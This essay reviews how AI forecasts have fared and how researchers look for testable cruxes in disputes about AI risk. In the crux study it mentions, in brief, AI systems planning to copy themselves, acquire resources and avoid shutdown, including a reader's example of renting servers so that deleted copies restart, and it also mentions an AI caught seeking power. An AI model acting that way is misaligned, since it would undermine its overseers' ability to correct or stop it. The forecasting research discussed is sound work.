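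A reader could also accept the rating and disagree about values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that red meat is harmful, and that if it is, eating three fewer portions a week would save 7 lives per 1,000 people. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 7, or about 2 lives per 1,000. That is enough for someone who would cut back for a benefit of 1 in 1,000, but not for someone who would want 5 in 1,000. A health minister responsible for 250 million adults might consider the total instead, which is over 500,000 lives. The panel took the individual's point of view and had reviewed studies of how attached people are to meat. It also left out animal welfare and the environment, so a reader who cares about either could accept everything it wrote about health and still reject its advice.

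The papers still provoked a fight, and some prominent nutrition researchers asked the journal to hold them back before they appeared. ACP Internist's *Reviews find little evidence of adverse effects from meat consumption* (2019) reports that an accompanying editorial predicted controversy but expected opponents to be "hard pressed to find appropriate evidence". The opponents didn't need new evidence, because they disagreed about which evidence was appropriate. Nobody can randomly assign thousands of people to eat steak or lentils for thirty years, so a system that initially rates the certainty of observational evidence as "low" will rarely find high certainty about diet and cancer.

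Johnston also told reporters that the panel had made "a weak recommendation", but Healio's headline, *No need for adults to eat less red meat, new guidelines say* (2019), left out the word "weak". Many readers probably took this as permission to eat steak, like the people who heard "don't buy" when a financial adviser said a stock was unlikely to rise. The panel could have reduced the risk of this misreading by publishing its ratings without a recommendation, but doctors and patients would then have had to do the weighing themselves.

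Both sides could cite later evidence. The 2022 review *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* found only weak evidence linking unprocessed red meat to bowel cancer, breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease, and none linking it to stroke. Its best estimate was that risk is lowest for people who eat no red meat, but the uncertainty interval for the safest amount ran from 0 to 200 g a day, which is a large steak. Two people could read this result correctly and still choose differently, one giving up red meat out of caution and the other continuing to eat it out of love for steak.

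## How have AI predictions fared, and who has paid for the misses?

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have made predictions with specific dates, so we can check many of them. The best-known early ones were decades too optimistic. Since about 2021, forecasters have often badly underestimated progress, and some have both overestimated and underestimated it in the same year. People tend to remember the most embarrassing cases, so the examples here don't show how wrong the average forecast is.

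### Predictions that were too fast

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He proposed no test, but the computers of 1985 would have failed any reasonable one. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell had made a more testable prediction, that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after they made it.

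Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved" within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Both deadlines passed without such a machine. Minsky later said that Life had misquoted him, so critics should probably rely on the 1967 prediction, which he wrote himself.

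In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He didn't say what "better" meant. AI now matches specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also choose which scans to take, advise other doctors and deal with unusual cases. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

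That defence supports Hinton's forecast better than his advice to stop training radiologists. Even if software had beaten radiologists at reading images by 2021, hospitals would still have needed people to do the rest of the job. Training a radiologist takes years, so a country that followed his advice would now have a serious shortage.

People who dispute Dario Amodei's best-known forecast mostly disagree about what he was forecasting. On 10 March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The six-month deadline fell in September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

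If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive put the share of AI-written code in some of the company's projects at 20% to 30%, and no one has shown that the share across the whole industry reached three times that in five months. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. This is a much narrower claim, and he made it after the deadline. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so whichever he meant, he was wrong by less than Simon or Minsky.

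The counting method matters as much as the choice of company. Suppose an AI drafts 900 lines of a program and a programmer writes the other 100. The AI's share of the code is 90%, but it falls to 45% if the programmer rewrites half of the AI's lines before the program goes into use. Neither figure measures how much of the programmer's job the AI has taken over, which is presumably what most listeners wanted to know.

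### Predictions that were too slow

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged a forecasting contest with cash prizes and clear resolution criteria. One question asked for the best score an AI would reach on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022, close to what they had expected for June 2025. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress", according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and he moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

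In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting other subjects, expected 2035 and put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Some of the world's best mathematicians made a similar mistake. In November 2024 Terence Tao looked at sample questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added an even harder tier the following July, when the best model scored about 5% on it. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of this tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

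Sceptics who said that AI would never do something have fared even worse. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an interview that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He concluded that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never going to learn about this". Chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly within a year. LeCun's broader view, that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence, is harder to test because developers now train models on images and other data too.

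Forecasters have underestimated some AI developments and overestimated others. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but it scored 81%. The same respondents expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they actually did. Read separately, these results would lead to opposite conclusions about whether forecasters expect too much of AI.

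### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read forecast published on 3 April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, people slow down and keep control, while in the other, companies race ahead and AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Its authors reported that almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

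*AI 2027* states that it aims for "predictive accuracy" rather than recommendations, and that it depicts one of many possible futures. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. The scenario's dates roughly matched the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

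The title *AI 2027* therefore led many readers to think that AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027, which its authors didn't quite believe. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that doesn't make arrival by then probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 17% chance to AGI arriving in 2025 or 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and smaller chances to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2028 and there is a 63% chance that AGI arrives after 2027. *AI 2027* could be an honest title for that forecast, though it would mislead a reader who saw only the title.

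The authors' median dates for AGI then moved back.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported this as a bigger change than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted autonomous coding "in the early 2030s" with the original 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained that articles like this compared its old most likely year with its new medians, and that several had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The group accepted some of the blame because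 it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. It added a note about them to the scenario only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about imminent AGI, pointed out that he had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" from the start. He also claimed that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy, and that AGI would not come during Trump's second term.

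Marcus was right that the future was very unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but the authors had said much the same. He was less fair in writing that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, because Kokotajlo's median of "around 2030" means roughly even odds. Marcus's own forecast has a clear deadline, the end of the presidential term in January 2029, though he and his opponents would still have to agree on what counts as AGI.

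In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. They later revised the estimate to 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

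They graded their own predictions, which can lead to generous scores, but they chose a stricter method than they had to. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given them 75% in February. Another result depends on which of their graphs a reader uses. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

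Forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. A much larger revision came in November, prompted by METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

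Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario that Marcus had declared postponed. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would then prefer an all-AI research team to the best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

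Several calculations support the new date. If the recent pace continues, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from how much faster researchers say AI makes them gives mid-2028. Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on evidence from the same company, Anthropic. The group admits that it rushed the post out and may have made errors.

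Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he wants plans that would also work if it takes longer. He adds that past failures of prediction "are not what is important", which is true for someone deciding what to do next year. Those failures do matter when deciding how much weight to give the new forecast, because the same group was surprised by slow progress in 2025 and by fast progress in 2026.

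The new forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so in this report's terms it is partly a projection. The forecasters want companies to pause or slow down. If companies do, and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, but many people will say it did and may cite the missed date as a reason not to slow down again.

### A claim nobody can score

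On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, she recalled that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

In November, a group of scientists asked the European Commission President to retract her statement. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published their letter with 73 signatures, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) put the number at more than 200 in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. The signatories objected that the Commission had relied on the claims of technology executives, which were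 "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives". A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

That reply is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect", but it did point to a real difference between what von der Leyen said and what some people heard. She said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's summary of the letter attributes to her the much bolder prediction that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning.

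With 2026 nearly over, the claim still has no clear result, because von der Leyen named no test and "approach" could mean anything from getting closer to almost equalling. If solving hard mathematics counts as reasoning, AI has gone well past most people. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, which asks players to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, gives a closer comparison. When it came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A supporter of von der Leyen could call that approaching human reasoning, while a critic could reply that puzzles are a small part of how people reason.

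The letter questioned the evidence for the claim as well as its truth. Even a clear success wouldn't fully answer it, because a prediction made for bad reasons can still come true. The signatories could accept everything AI did in 2026 and still maintain that the Commission should have consulted independent scientists first. But some of them also called the claim "hype", and that criticism looks weaker than it did a year ago.

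Von der Leyen didn't need the prediction to argue for a more flexible budget. About 90% of the EU budget is allocated in advance, and she wanted more room to respond to surprises, including floods and wars. If experts' dates for a major technology can move by decades within one budget period, that is a good reason for flexibility, whichever date is correct. Because she added "next year", her critics attacked the prediction and hardly mentioned the budget.

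### The charge of crying wolf

Many critics think AI researchers have raised so many false alarms that people should stop listening to them. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said in 2024 that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign against AI, Jones (2026) listed warnings about mass unemployment, extinction and loss of control, and concluded that "none of that has come to pass".

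Jones's list mixes warnings about AI with other technology forecasts, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's plan to put a man on Mars. They are good reasons to distrust each man on those subjects, but neither was a warning about AI. Jones links the claim that "unimaginable risks were imminent" to a news story about the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, although the statement gave no date. Jones also criticizes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who gave a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in about the next ten years, a period that has only just begun.

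Defenders of the warnings often reply that critics can't name a specific prediction of catastrophe that has failed. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so it is too early to call that a false alarm. Defenders also point out that a call for regulation is not a forecast of disaster. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, it was worried about spam and fake news, not extinction.

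This account is mostly right, but it is slightly too lenient on the safety movement. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models that might pose an existential risk, and set the threshold for that category at 10^23 computing operations. Developers had already trained models above that threshold, and people now use far larger ones every day. The proposal made no prediction, so no one can refute it, but an ordinary reader would reasonably take it as a warning that such models might be extremely dangerous. Some advocates also refuse to give dates, so they can never be shown to be wrong, as their critics have understandably noticed.

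In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) makes a better version of the charge by going back a century. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller places the 10% estimates for AI in this tradition.

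A long run of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims certainty. It is much weaker evidence against a 10% estimate, since ten independent dangers with a 10% chance each would leave us unharmed 35% of the time. Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on the warnings. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug", which made old software misread dates after 1999, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

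Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their forecasts less reliable. Employees do have financial and social reasons to think their work is momentous. On the Olympiad question, however, the AI experts were off by five years, while the superforecasters, most of whom had no stake in AI, were off by ten. One question can't settle the matter, but it suggests that working outside the industry doesn't guarantee accuracy.

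### Who has lost influence?

The clearest case of failed AI predictions costing anyone money came in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's main science funding body and found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Most British universities then lost their funding for AI research. Lighthill also had technical objections, so the broken promises weren't the only cause. Most of the researchers who lost funding had not made the famous predictions. Simon and Minsky, who had, worked in America.

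Those predictions, however, were promises of benefits that the funders had paid for. We can't assume that governments respond the same way to a warning of danger that hasn't come true.

Some American officials have cited failed forecasts when dismissing warnings about AI. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued, in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), that doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but the leading models were clustering at similar levels. He added that this "could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, also said in 2025 that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill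 of goods" by *AI 2027*.

Officials did use the failed predictions, but those failures probably did not change their minds. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Sacks opposed federal regulation because it would harm innovation and American companies, delay AI's benefits and help China win the race. All of these reasons would still apply if every forecast had come true, and the concern about China would be stronger. Three months after declaring the doomers wrong, Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). Warnings that had lost their credibility would have been unlikely to turn the public against AI.

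Polls don't show a collapse either. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern about AI is not the same as trust in the people who warn about it, since someone can worry about their job and still think talk of extinction is silly. Jones writes that people are becoming more suspicious of the industry's claims, but gives no data.

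The people behind the two disputed forecasts of 2025 have kept their audiences. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, after the widely reported "delay" and before METR's findings made the early dates look plausible again. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reported that in the same month von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American AI companies together to discuss risks. The letter had warned that her earlier claim undermined Europe's scientific credibility. It may have done so among scientists, but she evidently didn't feel she had to stop talking about advanced AI.

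Shrishak and Birhane, who both signed the letter, argue that speculation about AGI leads the EU to waste money and build too many data centres. They cite a Commission AI project that will cost about €7 million over three years. The EU might well be spending badly, but its plan to expand computing capacity came out a month before von der Leyen's speech. Governments also have other reasons to want data centres, including ordinary business use and independence from American suppliers. Marcus similarly blames *AI 2027* for American policy without showing which decisions would have been different without it.

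People who believe a bad forecast are among those it harms. In a 2019 survey of Canadian medical students, Gong and colleagues found that about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of worries about AI. Hinton can't have influenced all of them, and the survey doesn't show how many would have made good radiologists. Hinton shared a Nobel prize in physics in 2024, and journalists now report his warnings about extinction far more widely than they reported his views on radiology.

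When a failed prediction does hurt other forecasters' reputations, it is usually because critics treat forecasters as a group. Sacks wrote about "Doomer narratives" in general, although people worried about AI disagree about how fast it will improve and whether one company will pull ahead. Someone who had predicted slow progress and several competing companies would have been right in August 2025, but Sacks's post would still have counted against them. Climate scientists have the same problem when celebrities' deadlines turn out to be wrong.

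Forecasters rarely face consequences for underestimating how fast AI will progress. Hundreds of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast that AI would approach human reasoning "next year", but nobody seems to have asked for an explanation of the earlier forecast, "around 2050", which the EU had apparently used to plan its spending for 2021 to 2027. By her account, less than 4% of that budget was flexible.

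## Can disagreements about AI be broken down into testable cruxes?

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter in dispute. If two people who disagree about AI policy share a testable crux, testing it may settle or at least narrow their disagreement. Researchers have tried this with skilled forecasters and AI safety specialists. The participants learned a good deal about where they disagreed, but still disagreed almost as much as before.

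### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit, teaches reasoning techniques, including one called "double crux". *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes it as a search, by two people who disagree about one statement, for a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to both their positions.

The two people start by making their disagreement concrete, for example by replacing "AI is dangerous" with a particular law. Each then asks what would change their own mind, rather than what might persuade the other person. They compare answers and look for one they share. Before testing it, they imagine learning the result and check that they really would change their minds. If they can't test it directly, they look for evidence that bears on it, or repeat the process with the crux as the new disagreement.

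Suppose Maya supports a law that would make AI companies wait 60 days before using a new model for their own research. Tom opposes it because he thinks Chinese companies would overtake American ones. "If they were only three months behind, I'd oppose it too," Maya says, "but I think it's more like a year." Tom replies that if it were a year, he would support the law. Their factual crux is how far behind Chinese companies are, and they can agree on a test, such as how many months it took those companies to match the scores of last year's best American models.

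Suppose the answer is eleven months. Tom finds that he still opposes the law, because it would also delay new medicines. For the sake of argument, he and Maya agree that the law would delay medicines by two months and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Maya says this makes the law obviously worth it, but Tom replies that it wouldn't be worth it to the people who would die in those two months.

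This is a value crux because they now agree on the facts but disagree about how to weigh those deaths against a small reduction in the risk of a much larger disaster. No benchmark can resolve that disagreement. They can stop arguing about China, and they might still compromise, perhaps by exempting medical research. Tom was also wrong about what would change his mind, which is a common problem with this method.

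### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger search for cruxes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full account in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They also published an article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Their forecasts hardly converged. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying, so the institute tried again with fewer people and much more time.

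The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It found most of the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, we can't infer from their forecasts what experts or forecasters in general believe.

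The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. In each call, one person from each side summarised the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best of these into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

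The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world economic output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

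The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but little of this was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have seen the same news without joining the study.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap either. In a final survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that some people may have missed something deeper, but most had at least heard and understood the case they were rejecting.

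### What is an answer worth?

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A question scores well only if a surprising answer is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially.

In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which would lower her forecast to 6.2%. A "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%. This average has to equal her current forecast, because if she expected her forecast to change on average, she should already have changed it.

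Value of information measures how much uncertainty the answer removes. The study's figures fit a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

At 25%, her uncertainty is 0.244. It would fall to 0.101 after a "yes" and rise to 0.264 after a "no". A "no" would leave her slightly less sure because it would move her probability to 29.7%, which is closer to even odds. The weighted average is 0.231, so she expects the answer to remove about 0.013, or 5%, of her uncertainty. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would remove all of it.

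The example is invented but typical of the study's findings. The median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3% of the crystal ball, and the median sceptic's 9.5%.

Some popular topics were worth nothing. The concerned group thought there was an 80% chance that the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the sceptics put it at 10%. This was a huge disagreement about a forecast, but the median participant on each side said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk at all. The same was true of whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year. People can therefore spend years arguing about AI and economic growth without touching the reason they disagree about extinction. (Growth may of course matter to them for other reasons.)

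### Why a good crux can leave the gap open

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks the question from the concerned participant in the example is irrelevant would start 24.9 percentage points away from her. A "yes" would narrow the gap to 6.1 points, and a "no" would widen it to 29.6. She gives "yes" a 20% chance, so her expected gap is 0.2 × 6.1 + 0.8 × 29.6 = 24.9 points, the same as before. If the sceptic thinks "yes" is less likely than she does, averaging their two probabilities of "yes" gives an expected gap larger than 24.9 points.

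Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by then that their estimate of the risk had halved. One concerned participant, under the alias Riley, would have lowered an estimate of 30% to 15% if they did and raised it to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire, whose estimate was 0.0000001%, wouldn't have changed it either way. Both expected a "no", so the expected gap between them grew from 30 points to about 33.

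To find questions that would bring people together, the researchers used another measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two particular people. The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". These are the forecasts of the median pair:

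| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The study combines their two estimates into a 22% chance of "yes". The average gap is then 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

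Blake and Yael get closer only if METR does not find the dangerous abilities. If it does, both become more worried, but Yael's concern rises much more. The question can't resolve "no" until its deadline at the end of 2030, so the best crux in the study is unlikely to bring the two sides together before then.

Measuring the change in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", a tenfold increase that could be enough to justify a costly precaution, but thought a "yes" had only a 1% chance of happening. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an answer that would raise it to 1% or higher, because that would already put their forecast above 0.1%.

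### Disagreements that no 2030 question reaches

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Sceptics would have learned most from hearing that the median superforecaster now put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, while the median sceptic would have learned nothing from the alignment researchers. Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds, but didn't assume the same of people whose reasoning they already considered poor.

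Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to broader views about how the world works. The sceptics thought that big changes usually take a long time and that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals when humans arrived, and thought that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill us all or that we will live safely alongside something smarter than we are.

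Even a shared forecast might not have settled the disagreement. The researchers also asked how a year of at least 15% growth in the world economy by 2070 would affect the likelihood of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten people thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

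People may also be wrong about what would change their forecasts, as Tom was. Researchers asked concerned participants how they would rate the risk of catastrophe if, by 2030, there had been two events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, their median answer was 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed an hour, it was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also said that particular AI policies would change their forecasts only a little, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because politicians were paying attention.

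### The 2030 questions so far

As of December 2026, few of the questions have a clear answer. One was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems. It has since solved major open ones, so the answer is very probably yes, unless the detailed criteria required something unusual. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The answer barely matters to the dispute, because the median concerned participant had expected to put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the median sceptic at 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no".

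Other questions look likely to resolve "no" but could still resolve "yes". No enforced international agreement has paused AI development for six months. The US, China, Russia and the EU haven't declared war on one another, and they would have to do so by the start of 2029 because the question requires a war that has lasted a year by 1 January 2030. If the US economy grew by about 2.5% a year from 2024 to 2026, it would need to average over 5% for the next four years to reach the 4% average in the growth question.

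The crux about METR remains unresolved. The assessments of Anthropic that METR published in 2026 addressed a different question, the speed of AI research. The two sides might also disagree about what counts as a "yes". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown just means renting servers from several companies, so that new copies start when someone deletes one, or whether the AI must break into secure computing centres, which is far harder. If METR reported only the first, a concerned participant could count it as a "yes", while a sceptic could say that nothing important had happened.

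### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the study didn't find the right cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic search in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to name a plausible event that would greatly change their estimate of the risk. Participants could then suppose that the event had happened and ask what later event would matter next. For example, an expert might first suppose that developers catch their AI seeking power by 2030, then ask whether they have fixed the problem by 2050. The possible answers form a tree, with a probability for each branch. This helps show how people would react to several surprises together, which the 2023 collaboration left out.

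The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. They rated nine of the 13 as more informative than any of the ten popular questions, and those resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as their popular counterparts.

A ninefold increase from such a low base is still small, however. The best popular question was worth 0.28% of the crystal ball. The best new 2030 question, worth 3.55%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The ratings came from superforecasters who doubted the risk, so they show what would inform sceptics, but not necessarily what would bring the two sides together. The method also took over 20 interviews and a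 lot of question-writing, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most users would need a less labour-intensive version.

A carefully chosen question can still be badly worded. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) announced a standing panel of experts, which the institute now runs. The institute gave the experts three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked for a share of the panel and not for the scenario's probability.

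A critic objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%. Likewise, two experts could both answer that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", even if one is almost certain of this and the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

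The critic also complained that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious and that the panel had no slower option. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower. That is true, but a reader who sees only the word "slow" wouldn't guess how much progress the scenario includes.

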